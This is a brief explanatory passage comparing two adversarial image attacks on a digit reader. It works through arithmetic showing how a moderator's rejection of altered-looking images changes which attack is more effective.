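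Counting valid images still ignores how noisy they look, which doesn't matter for the cheque reader but does for a system where a moderator rejects anything that seems altered. If the moderator rejected 60 of A's 600 valid images and 500 of B's 720, A would succeed on 540 digits and B on only 220, so A would again be the more dangerous attack.
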